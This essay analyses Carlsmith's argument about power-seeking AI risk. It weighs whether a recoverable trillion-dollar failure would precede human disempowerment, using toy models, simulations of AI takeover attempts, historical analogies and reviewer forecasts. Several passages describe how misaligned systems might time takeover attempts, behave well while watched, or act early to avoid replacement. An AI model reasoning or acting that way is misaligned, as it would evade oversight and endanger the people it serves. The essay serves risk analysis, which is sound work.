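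A system may also be able to do much more harm than it has any reason to do. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith points out that a system with ten minutes to finish a coding task might not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. But a very capable system with short-term goals can still do a lot of harm quickly. A trading system whose only goal is to maximize this quarter's profits might take over other firms' accounts and crash several markets, then have no reason to continue once the quarter ended. That failure could be recoverable however capable the system was.

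Even a system that wanted lasting control would face practical obstacles. Carlsmith's report discusses many things that might help it, including computing power, money, human workers, automated factories and secrecy. Most of these matter more for keeping power than for doing damage. Disabling payment networks might take only hacking skill, but controlling the world afterwards takes equipment and people. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Some research needs physical experiments, which faster thinking wouldn't speed up. And if a system killed everyone before machines could run the power stations, it would soon lose electricity.

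Aschenbrenner also expected other powerful groups, including other AI systems, to resist a misaligned AI system. He compared this to the way rivals hold China in check, even though it has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He suggested that navies could stop shipments of computer chips or that missiles could destroy data centres. He therefore thought AI systems might well do damage on the scale of climate change, but that people would very likely stop them from taking over. Carlsmith replied that most of the computing power goes into training a system, so a system that has already been trained could be a serious threat without controlling much of the world's computing power.

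Soares thinks that advanced biotechnology, microscopic machines or unlimited hacking would each get a system past most of these obstacles. Carlsmith found takeover by a single system harder to imagine without the first two. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on whether a system could design a weapon that kills nearly everyone and have it built quickly with modest resources. If it could, the range is probably narrow for any system that wants everyone dead. If it couldn't, systems might for years be able to do trillions of dollars of damage but not to rule the world, as large states have been for about a century.

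The case for a wide range is strongest for losses that build up across many systems. It is weaker for a single large attack, because a system that can kill 50 million people with a virus may not need to improve much to kill far more.

### Which systems try and fail

Even if the range is wide, few failures may fall in it if AI systems wait until they can win. Carlsmith compares an AI system's decision to an employee's: she could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, but has only an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how happy she is in her job, and how much she fears getting caught. Classic arguments about AI takeover often assume a system so powerful that it is almost certain to succeed, so fear of failure hardly matters. A system inside the range can't be that confident,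 so fear of failure could hold it back.

Systems that plan well avoid attempts that are likely to fail, so the failures people see will come disproportionately from systems that misjudged their chances. Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* assumes that a system attempts a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. If a system waits until it correctly judges its chance of success to be 90%, its first attempt has a 10% chance of failing, but overconfident systems would fail more often.

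An AI system might try to take power and fail because it overestimated its chances. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world* (2023) notes that very capable people aren't necessarily good at judging how likely they are to be right. An AI system could learn to make accurate predictions where it can easily test them, yet still be wrong about a new kind of conflict with humans. If it had rivals with different goals, it might also have reason to act before they did. The post puts the chance of something like this at more than 10%, as a gut feeling, but only under assumptions about the speed of AI progress and the number of rivals, and those assumptions were themselves only moderately likely. The figure covers all failed attempts, however much damage they do, so it isn't an estimate of recoverable catastrophe.

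In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) used a simulation to show how overconfidence could matter even if most AI systems judge their chances well. In it, 1,000 systems secretly plan to defeat humanity, and each guesses how many years it needs to prepare. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses average 10 with a standard deviation of two. The system with the lowest guess attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, when it is nowhere near ready. With only 10 systems, the first attack usually comes after about 7.5 years, which is still too early. The first attacker had a decent chance of being ready only when titotal reduced the number of systems to three.

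In a second simulation, developers release better systems over five years. Later systems make better guesses and need less time to prepare, but the early ones have a head start. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, and the median attacker is 7.6 years short of the preparation it needed.

These results assume that the systems make mistakes independently. A thousand copies of one model would probably make similar guesses, so they might behave more like a single system in the simulation. titotal also acknowledges that the argument fails if AI capabilities jump very suddenly, because a system could go from harmless to unbeatable before a weaker one attacked. Soares expects something close to such a jump, so the simulations don't show that he is wrong.

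They are also weak evidence about failures above the damage threshold. As titotal notes, the systems that are worst at judging their chances will probably also be worst at carrying out an attack. In the future titotal imagines, failed attacks kill dozens of people at first and later several thousand. At $10 million per life, 5,000 deaths come to $50 billion, a twentieth of Carlsmith's threshold. The selection effect is therefore a good reason to expect failed attempts but a much weaker one to expect recoverable catastrophes.

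A system might also attempt a takeover knowing it will probably fail. *A "weak" AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* describes an AGI whose developers will soon replace it with a system that has different goals. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at zero. If it values carrying on as normal at 20, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 20%. If it expects to lose nearly everything when it is replaced, carrying on might be worth only 1, and a 2% chance would be enough. *Can the AI afford to wait* describes the same trade-off between acting with too few resources and losing the chance to act.

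But the system might prefer to wait if it expected its successors to share some of its goals. A failed attack could alert people to the problem and lead them to solve alignment, and then the system would get nothing it wanted. Even systems that expect to lose everything wouldn't necessarily do much damage, since those with the worst odds of success are often the weakest.

Better security could make failures rarer but more expensive. If developers block every clumsy attempt by an AI to gain power, the first one to get through will probably come from a more capable system. That system might do a trillion dollars of damage before anyone stopped it, or people might never manage to stop it.

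### How long systems stay in the range

A toy model can show why speed matters so much. Suppose that, while the most capable AI systems are in the range, recoverable failures costing over $1 trillion happen at an average rate of 0.5 a year, or one every two years. Suppose also that each failure is independent of the others. The chance of at least one during T years is then:

P(at least one) = 1 − e^(−0.5 × T)

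Here e is about 2.718, and e^(−0.5 × T) is the chance of getting through the whole period without a failure.

| Time to cross the range | Expected number of failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 1.5 | 78% |
| Two years | 1 | 63% |
| Three months | 0.125 | 12% |
| A weekend | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The daily danger from the systems is the same in every row. If they cross the range in three months instead of two years, people are much less likely to see a costly failure first, because there is less time for one. In his comments to Carlsmith, Soares said that AI's help with AI research might decide whether the "endgame" lasts three months or three years. He thought this difference mattered much less for survival than how well people had prepared. It would still greatly affect the chance of a recoverable catastrophe.

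The rate of 0.5 is invented. At one failure a year, the chance of at least one would be 86% over two years and 22% over three months. At one every ten years, it would be 18% and 2.5%. The rate would probably rise as companies deployed more systems, and might fall if people responded well to the first failure, though the 2026 post *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers it quite plausible that no warning will bring an adequate response. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* recommends using simple models of AI takeover to find which uncertainties could reverse the result, not to predict a particular course of events. In the model used here, the result depends only on the product of the rate and the crossing time, so the two matter equally.

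Some evidence about the speed of AI progress comes from METR, which tests AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, mostly in software, that the model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the estimates that METR updated in 2026, estimates that this horizon is growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months, up from about threefold a year before 2024. The author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power.

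At that pace, the time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in three months and a hundredfold in two years. Developers could therefore cross the range in three months if killing everyone takes less than twice the time horizon needed to do a trillion dollars of damage, but would need two years if it takes a hundred times as much. The pace of progress doesn't determine how wide the range is. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, which would stretch the hundredfold range to almost four years and raise the chance of a costly failure from 63% to 86%.

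Nobody knows where either end of the range falls on METR's scale. Skill at writing software is also a poor guide to whether a system could build a weapon or hold on to power. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI progress has units that always represent the same improvement. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. METR's result therefore supports Soares's view that AI capabilities are rising quickly, but not his view that only a small improvement separates a costly system from a lethal one.

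### Why a narrow range makes the threshold matter less

The toy model also shows how the width of the range affects premises 4 and 5. Suppose there are 100 futures in which AI systems will disempower humanity unless a costly failure leads people to stop them first, and that people do stop them in half of the futures with such a failure. Both assumptions only simplify the arithmetic.

| Time to cross the range | Futures with a costly failure first | Recoverable catastrophe | Disempowerment |
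|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 78 | 39 | 61 |
| Two years | 63 | 32 | 68 |
| Three months | 12 | 6 | 94 |

Assume that every takeover also passes the damage threshold, so premise 4 is true in all 100 futures and the last column gives the probability of premise 5. If the crossing takes two years, raising the threshold until only disempowerment passes it would lower the probability of premise 4 from 100% to 68% and raise that of premise 5 from 68% to 100%. If the crossing takes three months, neither probability could change by more than six percentage points.

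The three-year row matches Carlsmith's 39 recoverable catastrophes only because of the invented rate and the assumption that half turn out well. His figure could be right even if systems don't spend three years in the range, since it could also include losses from many weak systems or a failure by a capable system with limited goals. Someone who considers only a single system attempting a takeover should probably put the number well below 39.

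Even if Soares is right that few systems can do a trillion dollars of damage without being able to kill everyone, many might be able to do $10 billion of damage and no more. In that case, lowering the threshold from $1 trillion could change the probabilities a lot, even though raising it could change them only a little.

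## Does a costly failure make disempowerment more or less likely?

A trillion-dollar failure would be evidence that alignment is difficult, since power-seeking systems would have got past every earlier safeguard. It might also prompt governments and developers to make later systems safer. A heart attack is similar. People who have had one are more likely than others to die of heart disease, because the attack is a sign of damaged arteries. But the fright may make them give up smoking, and they may then outlive someone with equally damaged arteries who had no warning. So a person can believe both that an AI disaster would make people more careful and that it would be a terrible sign.

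### Why the news is never reassuring by itself

Suppose a forecaster learns only that AI systems have passed the damage threshold by seeking power. She doesn't know whether anyone has stopped them. If every takeover passes the threshold, this news can't lower her probability of disempowerment. The earlier equation, P(D) = P(H) × P(D given H), rearranges to:

P(D given H) = P(D) / P(H)

P(H) can't be more than 1, so dividing P(D) by it gives a number at least as large as P(D). With Carlsmith's numbers, 26% divided by 65% is 40%.

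News of a high-impact failure rules out the 35 of the 100 futures that had no such failure, none of which ended in disempowerment. All 26 futures that did end in disempowerment are among the remaining 65, so its probability rises from 26% to 40%. Expecting a strong response to the failure doesn't lower that figure, because she should already have allowed for the response when she estimated P(D).

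A costly failure raises her probability of disempowerment more if she thought the failure was less likely. If she had given P(H) 90%, her probability of disempowerment would rise only from 26% to 29%. If she had set a much higher threshold and given P(H) 40%, it would rise to 65%. Relatively minor failures can cross a low threshold, so crossing it is only weak evidence that disempowerment will follow.

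The proof fails if AI systems can take over without passing the threshold. In the earlier example with missed cases, 5 of the 35 futures with no high-impact failure (14%) ended in a quiet takeover. The rate of disempowerment among high-impact futures was 40%, so passing the threshold was still evidence for disempowerment. It would be evidence against disempowerment only if more than 14 of the 35 ended in a quiet takeover. Someone who thinks people will probably lose control gradually and peacefully could believe that, and could then take some comfort from a costly failure.

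### A hard world and an easy world

The increase from 26% to 40% could occur even if the failure itself made nothing worse. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it's hard, AI systems have a 90% chance of passing the damage threshold and, if they pass it, a 55% chance of disempowering humanity. If it's easy, the chances are 40% and 6%. These figures are invented to match Carlsmith's totals.

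| Alignment | Futures | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | P(D given H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | 45 | 24.8 | 55% |
| Easy | 50 | 20 | 1.2 | 6% |
| All futures | 100 | 65 | 26 | 40% |

Before any failure, the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. After a failure, she puts the chance at 45 out of 65, or 69%. Her probability of disempowerment rises because the failure is evidence that alignment is hard.

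Suppose that a high-impact failure in the hard world provokes a strong response, which halves the chance of disempowerment there from 55% to 27.5%. Disempowerment then happens in about 12.4 hard futures and 1.2 easy ones. That is 13.6 of the 65 high-impact futures, so the probability of premise 5 is about 21%.

A forecaster who expects this response should have started at about 14%, so passing the threshold raises her probability of disempowerment by half, to 21%. Although 21% is lower than the original 26%, the failure isn't reassuring, because the 26% applies to a forecaster who expected a weaker response.

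### What people learn by surviving one

Learning that people have corrected the failure always lowers the forecaster's estimate of takeover risk below 40%, unless no takeover ever happens at the first high-impact failure. Whether her estimate also falls below where it started depends on how many of the 26 takeovers would have happened at that first failure and how many would have happened later, after people had recovered from an earlier disaster.

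| Takeovers at the first high-impact failure | Futures in which people correct that failure | Later takeovers | Chance of disempowerment after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 26 | 40% |
| 6 | 59 | 20 | 34% |
| 13 | 52 | 13 | 25% |
| 20 | 45 | 6 | 13% |

The last column falls below the original 26% only if at least 13 of the 26 takeovers would have come at the first failure. A forecaster who expects any takeover to come at the first failure should therefore be greatly relieved to survive a trillion-dollar disaster, but she should also wonder whether she was wrong about how AI systems fail. One who expects a series of worsening failures, which Carlsmith finds plausible, should be less relieved, because she already expected to survive the early ones.

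How people regained control also matters. If researchers found out why the system sought power and could show that its successors didn't, the forecaster would have good reason to lower her estimate further. If soldiers destroyed the data centres and nobody learned what went wrong, she would know only that humans had won once against a system that was probably weaker than the next one.

### What a failure might cause

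We can isolate the effect of a failure by comparing two versions of the same hard world, with the same developers and flawed methods, where only one has an early, recoverable disaster. Comparing the 65 high-impact futures with the other 35 would instead make failures look purely harmful, because every takeover is among the 65.

Carlsmith's report lists three underlying problems: alignment is technically difficult, people have strong incentives to use risky systems, and many developers are in a position to take the risk. He thinks an adequate response would probably have to address at least one of them. By that standard, shutting down the system that caused the failure would not be enough.

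In his answers to Open Philanthropy's review questions, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that people could tell one AI system to fight another, for instance by countering its hacking or disinformation. He doesn't think this would be very hard, even if alignment is. Carlsmith replies that the defending system may also be misaligned, and that people who want it to win will be tempted to give it more resources and autonomy. A frightening failure could then lead people to give more power to the next system.

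They disagree more deeply about whether competition between AI systems would protect humans, as Aschenbrenner expects. Carlsmith imagines very powerful systems that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They are evenly matched, so none can take over, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. He thinks people would be safe if they could build aligned systems that kept up with the misaligned ones. Without those, he regards better cybersecurity, control over computer chips and existing military strength as mostly "a temporary fix if it works at all". Temporary protection might still halve the 55%, if researchers used the time to solve the technical problem.

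A costly failure could also make the world easier to take over. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system may behave well for a long time after deployment because it expects people to catch it if it doesn't. If another system's attack has left governments in disarray, the misaligned system may no longer have a reason to wait. So the 55% could rise after a disaster. The evidence on whether a strong response would outweigh this effect is thin and mostly indirect.

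### How people have responded to other disasters

Soares expects people to waste the opportunity. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he asks whether Covid-19 will lead governments to end gain-of-function research and answers, "lol no. Not even close." In this research, scientists alter viruses in ways that can make them more infectious or deadly. He gives the same answer on whether anyone will build and maintain the machinery for producing vaccines quickly.

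He thinks this research has doubtful benefits and only a handful of academic defenders, whereas AI is already useful and earns enormous sums for powerful companies. If governments can't stop the research, he sees no reason to expect them to control AI. He adds that after an AI disaster, researchers will find it easy to say that the system made its mistake only because it was too stupid. Carlsmith found the gain-of-function example "fairly compelling".

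The pandemic example is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Soares asks whether governments will stop the research conclusively and everywhere, but a much weaker response could still halve the risk. Scientists also disagree about whether research had anything to do with the pandemic, so the case for a ban rests on a disputed cause. An AI company would have a harder time defending its system if investigators had traced a disaster to it.

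Soares repeated his view in a 2022 post, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that governments' response to Covid-19 refutes the belief that they are rational and quick, but does not show that they never act strongly. The commenter thought a fair assessment would include cases in which they did.

Carlsmith's counterexamples are the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, after which people retreated from nuclear power. He also mentions human cloning, which people have largely avoided for ethical reasons, and chemical weapons, which he believes armies used less in the Second World War than in the First.

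Judging by the nuclear cases, the size of the damage may be a poor predictor of the response. Chernobyl did less than $1 trillion of damage and Three Mile Island far less, while Covid-19 did many trillions. If Soares and Carlsmith are both right about their examples, the smaller disasters changed policy more. In the nuclear cases, the public could see which machines had failed, utilities had other ways to make electricity, and radiation frightened people out of proportion to the harm it did. AI might also provoke disproportionate fear, but companies that depended on it might not have a substitute.

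*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews other differences. Software is easier to copy and hide than a reactor, AI has progressed much faster, and private companies lead its development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. All three would make a shutdown harder to enforce. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) points out that American regulators updated their safety rules after Three Mile Island and again after the 2011 Fukushima accident, whereas writers on AI often describe a catastrophe that allows no second chance. That description fits a takeover, but a recoverable catastrophe does leave a second chance, so the nuclear record is more relevant to premise 5 than to AI risk in general.

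Carlsmith uses climate change as an example of warnings that didn't work. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national leaders were paying attention by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus was forming in the 1980s. More than thirty years later, the problem was still getting worse. He concedes that harm from AI could be more sudden and easier to trace. But the comparison still applies to failures that build up slowly across many systems, where no single loss is large enough to alarm anyone.

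Aschenbrenner and Soares draw opposite lessons from the pandemic. Aschenbrenner thinks societies are far too cautious about new technology. American regulators suspended the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous new variant was spreading. In 2020, no country ran trials that deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers, although he thinks such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and given a country that ran them a huge advantage. He doubts that competition will make governments reckless with AI, since it didn't during the pandemic. Carlsmith accepts that this kind of caution could help, but cites gain-of-function research as a counterexample.

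Both men could be right about Covid-19. A vaccine maker can't sell a vaccine until a regulator approves it, so a cautious regulator can stop it by withholding approval. Virus experiments don't need approval in every country, so restricting them requires new rules and somebody to enforce them. AI development in 2026 is closer to the case of virus experiments. A disaster would be more likely to halt it if a licensing system already existed.

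Carlsmith and Soares come closest to agreeing about the largest failures. Carlsmith can imagine an attack that kills 50 million people leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb any rival that built a large enough computing cluster. Even Soares thinks such an attack might change attitudes.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree more about how developers would respond to an earlier, less damaging warning. Soares predicts that if a company found its AI system drawing up plans to kill everyone, it would retrain the system until the plans stopped appearing and then carry on. Carlsmith expects a much bigger reaction to anything that blatant, but is less sure about subtler signs.

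### Responses to AI incidents

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares what happened after shocks involving self-driving cars and deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). The 17 car events were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three deployment milestones. Fatal crashes led to rapid pauses. Uber, for example, suspended its tests within nine days of a death in Tempe, Arizona. New image and video generators led to more deepfake incidents, but the industry showed no comparable restraint.

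The study attributes the difference to who controls the technology. A few identifiable companies run self-driving cars and have regulators and reputations to worry about, while anonymous users worldwide make deepfakes. This is an interpretation of two cases, and for cars it rests partly on timing. If a company stops within days of a crash, researchers can't separate the effect of the crash from the effect of the response. Incident counts can also mislead. After the self-driving company Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, reports in a public incident database rose because of press coverage, while official records showed its collisions falling almost to zero.

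If the pattern holds for power-seeking AI, the response will depend on the kind of failure. A company can recall a system that runs only in its own data centres, but not one that has copied itself onto thousands of strangers' computers or a model that anyone can download. Suppose half of the high-impact failures in the hard world are visible and traceable and bring the strong response, while the other half change nothing. The 55% then falls to about 41%, and premise 5 comes to about 30%, roughly midway between the 40% and the 21%.

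Two cases are a small basis for that estimate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as an open question how a warning shot can "translate into useful changes" and calls for historical case studies.

### The 2026 proposals to slow AI development

The reaction to the AI incidents of 2026 is evidence only about warnings far below the damage threshold, and it is imperfect evidence even about those. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the pressure for a slowdown to several disclosures, some of which concerned growing ability rather than loss of control. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. In June, it disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a globally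 coordinated way to pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs.

A week after that, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork, coordination will come too late or through much worse methods. On this view, the letter's main value would be to make a strong response possible after a larger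 failure.

The signatories said that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but a company that slows down while the others carry on loses out. Axios also reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that US companies and officials fear losing their lead to China. These are the business interests Soares had in mind.

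On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objected that the companies didn't need Washington's permission to slow down.

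OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks, so Sacks had a point. But a delay of a few weeks hurts a company much less than falling a generation behind, so the pauses don't show that companies would give up their lead voluntarily.

On September 29, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, also welcomes steps by the US government to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. It proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and control over the overall pace. Under the proposal, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), a company would wait 60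 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei rejects a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of this plan outside Anthropic as chilly. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that a large company can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses building small custom models can't. Any response would face a tradeoff here, even after a far worse failure. Exempting small developers would make the rules cheaper and fairer, but would leave more people free to take risks, which is one of the three problems Carlsmith thinks a response may need to fix.

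Public alarm hasn't turned directly into legislation either. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, cites a poll in which most Americans thought AI was bad for society. Yet many of the lawmakers and officials Curi interviewed were annoyed with the people giving the warnings. Some complained about executives who promise prosperity and predict doom in the same appearance. Others resented learning late about incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the agencies once its reviews were complete. People who distrust AI companies may discount the next warning or decide that the companies need outside control.

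Some binding rules existed before the summer. In June, Amodei credited transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but argued that the risks "are clearly here" and that AI needed stricter regulation, modelled on the agency that oversees aviation safety. Eleven weeks after his September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and "no real enforcement". Eleven weeks is a short time for Congress, but at the pace METR's data suggest, the length of task that AI models can complete grew by more than 60% in that period.

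So far, small warnings have led to short pauses, a letter, a voluntary accord and a detailed proposal, but not to the binding limits that many of the people closest to the technology want. This gives some support to Soares's prediction, though Carlsmith never expected early warnings to be enough. This evidence bears mainly on premise 4, because the failures that prompted these responses were far below the damage threshold.

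It bears less directly on premise 5. A trillion-dollar failure after years of inaction would leave governments with several obvious measures still to try. If Congress had already passed Amodei's limits and companies had obeyed them, the same failure would be worse news, because it would have happened despite one of the better responses available.

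## How did reviewers and forecasters divide the probability?

Few of the people who have studied Carlsmith's argument closely divide the probability between recoverable catastrophe and disempowerment as he does. Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters to read a draft of his report and assign their own probabilities to its premises. Twelve of their reviews are public.

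The survey asked only for rough numbers, on claims it described as imprecise. It explained probabilities in terms of bets. For example, someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely would rather bet on one face of a ten-sided die than on the event, if either bet could win $10,000. For premise 4, reviewers saw Carlsmith's wording, including the $1 trillion damage threshold.

The table shows the answers that accompany *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. All its probabilities assume that premises 1 to 3 are true. Multiplying the probabilities of premises 4 and 5 gives the probability of disempowerment, and subtracting that from the probability of premise 4 gives the probability of a recoverable catastrophe. In his separate comments, Soares gave a single 95% for premises 4 to 6 combined, so his row shows only the limits this figure implies.

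| Reviewer | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Disempowerment | Recoverable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 13% | 52% |
| Ben Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 40% | 26% | 39% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 15% | 35% |
| David Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 30% |
| David Wallace | 95% | 75% | 71% | 24% |
| Neel Nanda | 63% | 64% | 40% | 23% |
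| Christian Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Eli Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% | 18% |
| Nate Soares | at least 95% | at least 95% | at least 95% | at most 5% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Anonymous 1, a software engineer | 10% | 90% | 9% | 1% |

A second anonymous reviewer, an academic computer scientist, gave premise 4 more than 80% and premise 5 far less than 1%. Those figures would put the probability of a recoverable catastrophe at about 80%, but the reviewer gave no figure for premise 3, so it isn't clear which futures the other answers apply to.

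The reviewers' median for premise 4 is 65%, the same as Carlsmith's figure, but their median for premise 5 is 64%, compared with his 40%. Only Aschenbrenner and Levinstein give recoverable catastrophe a higher probability than Carlsmith does, and the reviewers' median for that outcome is 23%. Open Philanthropy chose the eleven reviewers, so these medians describe only that group, not expert opinion in general.

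Reviewers who gave premise 4 a high probability mostly gave premise 5 a high one too. The four reviewers at 90% or more on premise 4 were all at 75% or more on premise 5, and Thorstad was low on both. Counting Soares as 95% on each, the correlation between the two sets of estimates is about 0.4, or about 0.8 without the anonymous engineer. If the reviewers had agreed about the future and only pictured different amounts of damage, the correlation would be negative. Some reviewers may still have had different disasters in mind, but most of the variation seems to come from how dangerous they think AI is.

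### Aschenbrenner and the anonymous engineer

Aschenbrenner and the engineer give similar probabilities of disempowerment, 13% and 9%, but divide them between the two premises in nearly opposite ways. Aschenbrenner thinks a trillion-dollar failure is more likely than not, but that people would keep control in four out of five cases. The engineer gives such a failure a 10% chance and thinks people would almost never recover from it. Aschenbrenner therefore puts the probability of a recoverable catastrophe at 52%, while the engineer puts it at 1%.

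Different thresholds could produce this pattern without any disagreement about AI. Suppose Aschenbrenner kept all his beliefs but took "high-impact" to mean a failure so bad that nine out of ten such failures lead to disempowerment. He would then have to give premise 4 about 14% to keep the product of the two probabilities at roughly 13%. His numbers would be 14% and 90%, close to the engineer's 10% and 90%.

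Their reasons suggest, though, that they disagree about when people would step in. The engineer expects warning shots and ordinary feedback to prevent high-impact failures early, and thinks developers may need better control over a system's decisions before they can make it more capable at all. Aschenbrenner expects the damage to happen before people step in. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he accepts Carlsmith's 65% because damage on the scale of climate change seems "quite plausible" to him, and he notes that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI.

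The comparison with climate change suggests that the two of them may have counted different kinds of damage toward the same dollar figure. Climate damage builds up over decades from millions of sources, and someone who counts losses of that kind will reach a trillion dollars much sooner than someone who imagines a single attack. The engineer thinks the comparison is misleading, because far fewer actors will be able to build APS systems than can emit greenhouse gases. Neither gave a probability for a smaller or larger sum. If the engineer had said 60% for $10 billion of damage, that would suggest a belief that people correct failures late but successfully. If the answer had still been about 10%, it would suggest a belief that people stop nearly all failures early.

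Aschenbrenner's 52% is also less reliable than it looks, because he took the 65% for premise 4 from Carlsmith and supplied only the 20% for premise 5 himself. He gave a reason for accepting the 65%, so he may well have believed it, but he might have chosen a different number if he hadn't seen Carlsmith's first.

More importantly, Aschenbrenner changed the meaning of premise 5. He wrote that his 20% mostly counts catastrophic disempowerment and leaves out "subtle misalignment". His example is an AI system that takes over and maximises economic output. He expects the result to be pretty good because output tracks human welfare fairly well, though the system might neglect opera. He compares this to a political party you dislike winning power. People would have permanently lost control, which is what Carlsmith's premise 5 describes, but under Aschenbrenner's numbers such a future counts among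 the 52 recoverable ones.

He said that if he had counted subtle cases in premise 5, he would have given premise 6 (that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe) less than 50%. Premises 5 and 6 trade off just as premises 4 and 5 do. His 20% and 50% multiply to 10%. If the subtle cases had raised premise 5 to 50%, premise 6 would have had to fall to 20% to keep that product, and the probability of recoverable catastrophe would have dropped from 52% to about 33%.

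Carlsmith doubts that there would be many subtle cases. He thinks that if AI systems permanently disempower humanity, people will usually have wanted to stop it and failed. Aschenbrenner thinks people would stop a system with really bad goals but be relaxed about one with nearly good goals. Carlsmith also expects that if a system maximised output hard enough, higher output would no longer mean greater welfare.

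Garfinkel instead applied part of the threshold in premise 3. In his answers to Open Philanthropy, he says he wasn't sure what counts as misaligned power-seeking in that premise, since some of it might be mild or benign, and that he was assuming "some minimum level of seriousness". He gave premise 3 a probability of 15%. His 50% for premise 4 therefore already excludes some harmless cases. If he had included them, his probability would have been higher for premise 3 and lower for premise 4, with no change in what he expected to happen.

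Reviewers also disagree about how likely premises 1 to 3 are. Aschenbrenner gives them a joint probability of 8%, and the engineer gives them 36%. Without assuming those premises, Aschenbrenner puts the probability of disempowerment by 2070 at about 1% and of recoverable catastrophe at about 4%. The engineer's figures are about 3% and 0.4%.

### The superforecasters

Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, ran a second, larger review. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker, started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over after the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. The contract was worth $231,000, according to Open Philanthropy.

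Twenty-one superforecasters read the report and answered the survey separately. They then moved to a shared platform, where some other superforecasters joined them and they could all see and challenge each other's forecasts. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for final changes and took the median of everyone's final answers. The medians for premises 1 to 6 were, in order, 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

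| | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (May 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Premises 1 to 3 all true | 20.8% | 41.8% |
| Premise 4, given premises 1 to 3 | 65% | 25% |
| Premise 5, given premises 1 to 4 | 40% | 5% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage by 2070 | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Recoverable catastrophe by 2070 | 8.1% | 9.9% |
| Disempowerment by 2070 | 5.4% | 0.5% |

The superforecasters put the chance of trillion-dollar damage from power-seeking AI at about 10%, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. They give premise 4, on costly failures, a probability of 25%, much lower than his, but they think premises 1 to 3 are twice as likely as he does, which nearly makes up for it. They also give recoverable catastrophe a slightly higher probability than he does.

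The main disagreement is over disempowerment, which Carlsmith considers ten times as likely as they do. Trillion-dollar damage is 2.5 times as likely as disempowerment in his estimate and 20 times as likely in theirs.

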